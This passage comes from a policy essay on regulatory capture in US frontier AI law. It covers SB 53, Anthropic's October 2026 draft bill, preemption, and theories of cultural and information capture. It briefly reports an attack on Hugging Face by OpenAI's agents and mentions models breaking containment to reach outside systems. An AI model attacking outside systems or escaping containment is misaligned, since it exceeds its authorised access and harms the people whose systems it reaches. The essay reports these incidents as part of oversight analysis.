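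Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade employers to discriminate but did not define discrimination. Employers who wanted to show they were complying set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread the idea that these measures would protect a company from lawsuits. Judges then began to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

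In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger showed that personnel journals had recommended complaint procedures as a legal defense well before courts accepted them as one. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend against some harassment claims by showing that they had a reasonable procedure that the employee had failed to use. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues studied about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to infer from structures such as complaint procedures that an employer had not discriminated. This evidence is limited because most disputes settle before a judge rules, and the mix of cases that reach judgment may have changed.

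Edelman's process does not require lobbying or bad faith, so Carpenter and Moss would not count it as capture unless companies set out to shape the law in their favor. The public could still get less protection than the legislature intended.

SB 53 is open to the same process. A large developer's framework must describe how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices" and how it judges whether its safeguards are adequate, but no official defines those practices or what counts as adequate. If every company adopted the same lax threshold, the attorney general would have little in the statute to cite against it.

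SB 1047 would not have avoided the problem, because "reasonable care" is vague and the bill told developers to consider industry best practices when working out what it required. But judges do not have to accept an industry's habits. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs had them. Under SB 1047 a judge could have ruled that the whole industry was careless, while under SB 53 a judge can mostly decide only whether a company did what it said it would.

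### The case for a modest law

Defenders of a modest law point to what companies did without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its safety policy. California law now requires large developers to have a safety framework and to report on a frontier model by the time they release it.

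Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued in his November essay that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. A binding rule also protects careful companies from being undercut by careless ones. SB 53 provides only part of this protection, because a company cannot stop publishing its framework but can weaken the commitments in it.

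SB 53's ban on false statements adds more. California could already sue a company for misleading consumers, but safety documents are written mostly for researchers and officials, and it would be hard to show that an ordinary customer had relied on them. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, regardless of who reads them, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The law also gives employees and journalists a published promise to compare with what the company does.

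The remaining argument is that nothing stronger could have passed. Anthropic gave this sort of reason for endorsing SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, which reports that the company had drawn lessons from the failure of SB 1047 and did not want to wait for Washington. The record outside California gives the argument some support:

- New York's original bill, which would have banned dangerous releases, became law only after Governor Hochul obtained amendments.
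- Utah's HB 286 was a transparency bill with California's revenue threshold. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law in May with one based mainly on notices. Both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, Broadband Breakfast reports, though no court had ruled.

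The evidence is mixed on whether a modest law blocks a stronger one. Illinois added audits ten months after California enacted SB 53, so the California law did not stop other states from going further. In New York, though, SB 53 seems to have served as the model for weakening a stricter bill.

The argument from feasibility has also lost force since the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders could push a safety bill through Congress, though the White House might resist it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation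 but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. A compromise that was reasonable in 2025 may therefore have been too generous to the companies by October 2026.

### Where the 50-person threshold came from

Anthropic's October draft is the clearest test of whether company-shaped laws demand too little, because the company has confirmed that the text is its own and a stronger bill, H.R. 9925, was already pending for comparison.

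The draft's threshold for blocking a model is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage, and New York's original bill used 100 people or $1 billion. California's SB 53 settled on the present figures, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company took its threshold directly from California law. That threshold is also far lower than the one in OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, which defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

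But the same threshold protects the public less in the draft than in SB 53. In SB 53 it defines the dangers a developer must plan for, so the developer has to consider any model that might cause such an event. In the draft it is what the government must prove before a judge can stop a model, and the danger must also be imminent.

The draft also has a narrower list of causes than SB 53. Mother Jones objected that it leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud, and that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. The blogger thezvi pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which caused far less than $1 billion in damage and in his view would not have triggered any of the draft's provisions. He overstates this a little, because the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems,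 and its blocking power depends on the risk of damage rather than on damage already done. But the Commerce Department would still have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

### Stopping a model under the draft

The two federal texts differ on whether the government could suspend a model before a court rules. Under H.R. 9925, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and the developer could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the Commerce Department won in court.

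The department would also have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports. Courts stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes in 2024, but they usually still give weight to an agency's factual findings, and the draft would remove that weight too. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

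Cimino replied that a court should be able to act quickly, much as it can in occupational safety emergencies. That comparison shows how high a threshold the draft sets. Under the workplace safety law of 1970, the Labor Department can also ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. But the danger need only threaten death or serious physical harm, even to a single worker.

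Anthropic had reasons to fear a government that could shut down models quickly. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who criticized the draft, accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a president could use against a disfavored company. This concerns the public as well as the company, because a government that can punish one developer for political reasons can threaten them all. H.R. 9925 addresses the concern with time limits, a right to a hearing and a bar on action by other officials, including the president. The draft Bullock criticized therefore gives up more enforcement than the concern seems to require.

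It also falls short of what Anthropic said in June. Amodei proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, and compared this with aircraft inspection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He also said that even more aggressive regulation might be necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

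### Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

Both federal texts rely on private evaluators whom the developer pays, but only H.R. 9925 would have the government license any of them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register but certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or define what makes a model safe.

Bullock argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding review at the lowest price. The draft forbids fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator that reports bad news can still lose next year's contract. Without federal standards, evaluators and their clients would also decide what counts as an adequate evaluation, as in the process Edelman described, but with the addition of an official register.

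An evaluation also needs consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework that would require a federal body to test models but not let it block their release. Under that framework, a developer could release a model if the tests ran past a deadline. The paper concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the body had the staff to keep up. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger, but the department would still have to go to court.

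The draft is better than H.R. 9925 in some respects. Bullock thought the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information were stronger, and he welcomed its requirement that developers employ evaluators continuously. Hashim thought it had good provisions on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. The draft would also let a judge halt a model that a company used only internally.

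### Preemption and Anthropic's reply

The draft would override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Calvin's main objection was to a further clause that seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. This power has a practical use because, thezvi notes, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Calvin thought the draft would protect the public less than existing law does.

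Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, judged the draft by Anthropic's own condition for preemption. The June framework accepted preemption only in return for a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the toughest measures the framework proposed. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. On that reading, it should have contained no preemption. He also asked how anyone who had watched the summer's incidents could think a proposal from June was still sufficient. Bores had a reason to go easy on the company, because a political group that had received $20 million from Anthropic had supported his campaign for Congress.

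Cimino answered that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He offered these replies to the main objections, which thezvi quotes at length:

- **Preemption.** Anthropic wanted it to be narrow and would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The wording had been "not precise enough", as Stanciuc reported.
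- **Blocking a model.** The standard of proof should prevent abuse but not be so high that the government could never use the power.
- **The threshold.** It was probably time to reconsider the figures taken from California.
- **Recent incidents.** The company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

He also noted that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it limited state regulation. This is the best argument for including preemption, but it does not explain why the draft's federal rules were weaker than those of a bill that already had sponsors from both parties.

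Cimino cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal law overrides state law. In both, the federal government does far more than Anthropic's draft would let it do. A federal commission licenses every nuclear plant before it operates, yet the Supreme Court held in 1984 that people injured by nuclear material could still claim damages under state law. In 2008 the Court ruled that federal approval blocked many state lawsuits over medical devices that had passed the most rigorous review, but in 1996 it had let such lawsuits proceed over a device that had gone through a much lighter review. These precedents support preemption when the federal review is demanding, a condition that Bores said the draft did not meet.

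Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised text by early December, but Amodei's November 30 essay describes a law that would meet many of the objections.

| Question | H.R. 9925, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model? | Commerce Secretary, subject to a later court challenge | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A government agency |
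| On what ground? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk above the threshold, from three causes | Capabilities above a set level without matching safeguards |
| Who would test or evaluate? | Licensed organizations for the largest developers | Registered evaluators that certify themselves | Government bodies or licensed third parties |
| Could states go further? | Not with "new" duties in three areas | Not in those areas, nor by suspending models | Largely yes |

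Bullock called the essay very good but said that Anthropic should be judged by its actions, since the only federal bill it had supported contained none of these ideas. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he predicted the company would keep opposing strong legislation and proposed a test in which someone writes the bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. His claim that everything in the company's lobbying record fits a wish for minimal oversight goes too far, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and concluded that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The test is still fair, and it would work equally well for OpenAI, Google or Meta.

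Even the essay's version might not prevent corrosive capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that nobody can yet reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. Case-by-case approval might therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." The judges Edelman studied made much the same mistake when they accepted a complaint procedure as proof of fair treatment.

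No member of Congress is known to have introduced Anthropic's draft, so it is not a case of regulatory capture. But it is evidence that in October 2026 the company was privately willing to ask for less on enforcement and state law than it had publicly asked for in June.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that a federal AI law must replace it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate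 rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

These figures are of little use for judging frontier safety, since they cover state laws on every use of AI. Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws are similar. Where two states require the same thing to different degrees, a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter rule, so a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking another. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict the data they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). When a state law directly conflicts with federal law, courts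 already rule that federal law prevails, even if the federal statute does not mention preemption.

A better argument for a ceiling is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, agreed at the same event that the federal government should deal with them. But he opposed even a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." How much a ceiling harms the public depends on how strong the federal rule is and how easily officials can update it. Anthropic's draft set a ceiling and gave officials almost no power to write new rules, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

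A federal floor requires someone to decide which state laws are more protective. That can be hard to judge, since a state might demand faster incident reports but accept less detail in them. Federal health-privacy law has worked as a floor for over two decades, and its regulations define what makes a state law "more stringent". Representative Trahan's revision of H.R. 9925 will probably need a similar definition.

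### Companies that sought preemption with little in return

Anthropic offered federal duties in exchange for preemption, while other companies sought preemption and offered much less in return. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal testing should get relief from state AI laws. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state laws, which contained no federal safety standard. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium before the Senate dropped it.

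The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It called for a single national framework and made Bores its first target. Meta put $65 million into its own midterm political effort and then withdrew $25 million, thezvi reports. Companies have also changed position, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking for a federal framework covering the largest laboratories.

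Divisions among the companies are another reason not to say that "the industry" obtained the state laws. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 would probably not have survived, and the captured outcome would have been the absence of that law. Critics would still have had to show, as with a weak statute, that the companies' lobbying produced the moratorium and that the public was worse off.

Influence is much harder to detect when no bill appears. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a smoke ordinance in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, since the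 company took no deliberate action, but the delay still left Gary's residents exposed to the smoke for longer.

Utah is a less certain case. Fiefia's bill failed after the White House opposed it in writing. Critics would need evidence that companies had asked the White House to intervene before calling this corporate capture, because the administration's own dislike of state AI laws is enough to explain its opposition.

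Companies have valued preemption enough to consider supporting unrelated policy in return. In June 2026, press reports suggested that the White House was weighing a deal in which large technology firms would support a package of online safety bills in exchange for some preemption of state AI laws. In *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), the R Street Institute urged the companies to refuse because it considered the safety bills unconstitutional. If the preemption had covered the frontier laws, the states would have lost them in exchange for rules unrelated to catastrophic risk.

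## Influence through shared ideas, status and control of information

Campaign money, letters to governors and draft bills leave a record, but a company can also influence a law without requesting anything specific, if officials already share its view of the problem or get most of their information about it from the company. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older view of capture, in which small groups with a lot at stake organize better than everyone else, with newer "cultural" or "cognitive" theories, in which an industry's ideas gradually take over an agency.

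### Kwak's account of cultural capture

James Kwak, a law professor, wanted to explain why American bank regulators so often did what banks wanted in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. One of his examples is a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised national banks, proposed a regulation that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to obey only South Dakota's rules on those fees, because it had located its card business there. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for Citibank.

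Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, did not claim that this proved capture. Someone could reasonably argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper, and the agency may simply have read the statute that way. Officials seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak asked how they came to believe it, and suggested that three features of their social world had helped:

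- **Group identification.** Officials are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group.
- **Status.** They are more likely to defer to people they consider richer, cleverer or more distinguished, even if the distinction has nothing to do with the subject.
- **Relationship networks.** They are more likely to agree with people they know socially.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on people who were not regulators. When researchers sorted participants into arbitrary groups, the participants gave more money to members of their own group. Swiss officer candidates assigned to platoons at random trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another study, researchers gave some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and those participants received better offers in a bargaining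 game.

Kwak thought that bank regulators were especially open to these influences. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so an official who met a bank's lobbyist might be facing a former colleague or imagining her own next job. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually do so because they care about the environment, but few people became bank regulators to protect consumers, because no agency had that as its main purpose until 2010. When staff setting up the new consumer bureau visited a large bank that year, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the bureau's staff. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

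### How to tell cultural capture from persuasion

Regulators are supposed to listen to arguments, and the banks had some plausible ones. Kwak distinguishes what an interest group argues from the circumstances in which officials hear it. Cultural capture occurs when an official accepts a banker's claim because they went to the same law school, and would have doubted the same claim from a consumer advocate. An official who accepts the claim because the data support it has simply been persuaded. She would probably explain her decision the same way in either case, and both influences may affect a single decision.

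Kwak wrote that it would usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture had decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he again conceded this "identification problem", because a regulatory decision always has more than enough possible causes. He doubted that anyone could separate people's motives in real regulatory policy, as experimenters can in a laboratory. He still thought cultural capture worth taking seriously, because rules against bribery do nothing about this kind of influence.

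Three kinds of evidence would make cultural capture more likely than persuasion, even if they could not prove it:

1. Officials accept a claim from an insider after dismissing a similar claim from an outsider with equally good evidence.
2. Officials keep their view after the evidence for it has weakened.
3. Their mistakes nearly always favor the industry, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes hurt it.

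Kwak's account of banking provides some evidence of this sort. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal, but the office kept its central provision. The officials may have identified with the banks, or they may have considered the objections and disagreed.

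Legislators' files could provide similar evidence on frontier AI. Suppose a company told a senator's staff that outside audits would delay releases by months, and an academic told them audits would take two weeks. If the staff asked only the academic for proof, that would suggest deference to the company, though not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

### Wagner's information capture

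Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described a kind of influence that works even on officials who distrust the industry. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how federal agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider all of them before it issues the final rule. The process can go wrong in the following way:

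1. No law limits how much a participant may submit, and court rulings give participants reasons to submit too much rather than too little.
2. The record fills with technical detail, which makes participation more expensive for everyone.
3. Groups that represent the public run short of staff and money. They also struggle to explain an obscure technical dispute to donors, so some drop out.
4. The agency is left with one well-financed side, which can threaten to sue and whose claims nobody else is checking. Some of that side's preferences get into the final rule.

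Suppose a company files 5,000 pages on a proposed rule, and a nonprofit's only analyst can read 200 pages a day. She would need 25 working days, or five weeks, to read the filing, so a 30-day comment period would end before she finished reading, let alone replied.

Wagner blames information capture on "filter failure", meaning that the law does not make participants condense what they submit, whereas appeals courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs. She argues that information capture can happen even if nobody is trying to manipulate the agency, because each participant may just be thorough. Companies can also make participation harder by keeping facts secret, since outsiders then have to work harder to find them or do without.

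The theory does not explain SB 53's enactment very well, because legislators, unlike agencies, may ignore any letter they receive. It is more relevant to what happens next. If H.R. 9925 passed, the Commerce Department would have to go through this process to change its thresholds. The disclosure laws also require developers to keep producing documents. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. An official who receives reports of that length from several companies may miss an important paragraph, and SB 53 sets no maximum length or common format. The disclosures are meant to inform the public, but they could overwhelm it unless somebody has the time and skill to read them.

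### What experts said in early 2024

The main study of such influence on American AI policy is still the one by Wei and colleagues, who conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the interviewees worked in American universities, research organizations, think tanks and advocacy groups. The others included one current and one former congressional staffer, and four people from European and British civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

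| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Examples that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials toward certain harms, measurements or models of regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding for laboratories, access to computing power, seats on advisory boards |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publicizing only favorable ones |
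| Status | 7 | Deference to engineers and to famous chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only one interviewee raised information overload, the concern closest to Wagner's theory. That interviewee cited the large number of companies that had commented on a voluntary federal guide to managing AI risk.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but a majority feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of those thought the idea of regulatory barriers did not apply to firms that could afford billion-dollar training runs. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would save them money while forcing competitors to match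 those practices. The transparency laws that followed largely fit that description, although they exempt small competitors from the heavier duties.

The counts show which channels worried experts, not how much any channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and interviewees are more likely to mention "agenda-setting" if they see it on a list. The study is also nearly three years old, and its interviews took place before California's legislature voted on SB 1047. One expert thought companies were not yet using regulation to keep rivals out because they had not succeeded in selling their products. The largest developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so that reason no longer applies.

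### What companies and their critics cite

More recent evidence comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which collected comments from companies and others on 40 requests concerning AI from ten federal agencies. Removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had annotated themselves. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, business comments should have cited more sources than other comments did.

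They cited less. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length:

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to business | Expected number in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

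Their results count against a simple version of that idea, in which companies bury officials in references. They say much less about influence in general, for several reasons:

- **Unpublished knowledge.** A developer that tells an agency what its internal tests found, or what a rule would cost, may cite nothing. That one figure could matter more to an official than nine references.
- **Volume.** Tran and colleagues held length constant and excluded extra attachments. This was a sensible way to compare citation habits, but it removes some of the bulk that concerns Wagner.
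- **Balance.** A group can cite nine papers that all support its own position. The data do not record what each comment argued, so the label "honest brokers", which Tran and colleagues give to civil society groups, goes further than the evidence.
- **Division of labor.** Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so a company may leave the legal argument to its association.
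- **Effect.** Many of the requests never led to a regulation, so nobody can tell whether the sources changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The study also leaves out legislatures, private meetings and the period before officials decide what to ask the public. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the time before drafting begins might be the most important, because that is when officials decide what kind of law they want.

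### Company vocabulary in the statutes

Several terms in frontier AI law came into use at companies or in work that their employees helped to write. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, helped to establish "frontier" as the usual word for the most capable models. Its writers included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as people at universities and think tanks. SB 1047 called a developer's safety document a "safety and security protocol". SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework", the title Meta gave its own policy in February 2025. SB 53 also lets a developer publish the required report on a new model as part of a "system card" or "model card". Researchers mostly at Google proposed model cards in a 2019 paper.

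SB 53 contains part of the idea behind Anthropic's phrase "responsible scaling", though not the phrase itself. The law requires large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows them to use several tiers of thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been organized around such tiers since 2023.

Vocabulary can carry assumptions. "Frontier" directs attention to the newest and largest models, and away from older models that millions of people already use. "Framework" suggests a document whose author decides what goes in it. "Responsible scaling" assumes that developers will keep building more powerful systems and leaves open only how they should do so. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary policies had "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The researchers added that this is not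 always harmful, since self-regulation can be beneficial.

Governor Newsom's record shows how hard it is to judge whether industry ideas have influenced a lawmaker. In 2024 he objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size, and a year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. He may have absorbed the industry's way of thinking, the expert group he had convened may have persuaded him, or there may have been no better test available. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", the same title Meta had given its own document, but the match doesn't show that Meta influenced the law.

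Shared vocabulary also has practical benefits, since the public would find it harder to compare documents if every state and company used a different name for the same kind of document. Shared terms do more harm when officials let companies decide what they mean, as SB 53 does by not defining an adequate safeguard.

### Attention to some harms over others

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, fraud against individuals, and people's dependence on chatbots. Some critics think companies encourage a focus on catastrophic risk because distant disasters are less awkward for them than the effects of products they already sell. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and images had also allowed police, military and surveillance uses to escape notice.

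In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) tried to measure which harms get attention by searching for keywords in the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025, and in papers at major AI conferences. Developers regularly discussed hate speech, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors, but said very little about users who lose skills or become addicted because they rely too much on AI. In 2025, only ten of about 18,000 conference papers dealt with such threats to thinking and mental health.

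Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and that academic researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities. They also offer more innocent explanations, such as that addiction is harder to test for than a violent image because it develops over many conversations. They acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, and a keyword search will miss papers that describe the same problem in other words.

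The same figures undermine the claim that fear of catastrophe has displaced all other concerns. The most common safety topics in the conference papers were factual errors, and discrimination and hate speech. Substantially fewer papers covered malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. California's legislature also addressed both catastrophic and other harms in the same year. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

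AI companies also have different agendas. Anthropic's executives warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Wei and colleagues' interviewees more often described companies telling officials that regulation would cause the United States to lose an "arms race" with China. Legislators who believed the second message would probably pass no frontier law. Concern about catastrophic risk could displace other subjects in a law that passes, but an official who takes that risk seriously is also more likely to regulate the largest developers than one who thinks mainly about China.

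### Academics who depend on companies

Officials who distrust companies often turn to university researchers, but many of these researchers also have ties to the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

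Academic researchers can also depend on companies for computing power. Universities can rarely afford to train very large models, so a researcher who wants to study one may need a company's permission, computing credits or collaboration. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that this produces research useful to whoever owns the computers. A researcher may also avoid a project that might lose her that access, and the published record would not show that she had done so.

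Companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind by giving professorships, advisory posts or time away from teaching to academics who already agree with them. These academics remain sincere, but officials hear from them more often than from academics without company support.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues report that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit AI companies that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article states that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Casper and colleagues compare some demands for more evidence with the tobacco industry's methods of delay, and observe that Newsom also called for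 an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047.

One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the AI company World Labs. She publicly opposed SB 1047, and after the veto she helped lead Newsom's expert group, whose recommendations Senator Wiener credited when he rewrote SB 53. This is about as direct a path from industry to a statute as there is in the public record, but it does not show that her company ties determined her advice. The group's report also supported outside assessment of models, which SB 53 does not require. Researchers without such ties have made similar arguments about evidence. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have written that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is not meaningful.

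Disclosing affiliations is worthwhile because it lets officials ask better questions. It does not tell them whose argument is right.

### Staff who move between companies, nonprofits and government

Few people understand frontier AI well, and they often move between companies, nonprofits and governments. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a nonprofit research group and later led AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British government's equivalent. A former OpenAI researcher founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for several developers. This is one reason people question how independent such evaluators can be.

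Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave earlier examples. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have benefited the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. One former staffer said such expertise could make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might mean the advisers had corrected mistakes, or that they had weakened good proposals. The interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem in AI policy, but several expected it to grow once there were laws to interpret.

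Under Kwak's theory, it matters which group these people identify with. In early 2024 no interviewee thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with banks. A more plausible group is the community worried about catastrophic risk, some of whose members work at Anthropic and others at nonprofits or in government. An official from that community might trust Anthropic's staff more than Meta's.

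The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 counts against the idea that sharing developers' concern about AI risk makes people less critical of them. Many of the bill's harshest critics, including Nathan Calvin and Charlie Bullock, work for groups concerned with AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI and now criticizes the leading developers. Their concern seems to have made these people quicker to notice weak provisions. But they are advocates, who gain credibility from criticizing a company. An official who hopes to work for one has less freedom to criticize it, and nobody seems to have studied whether such officials treat developers more leniently.

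### Concerns older than the companies

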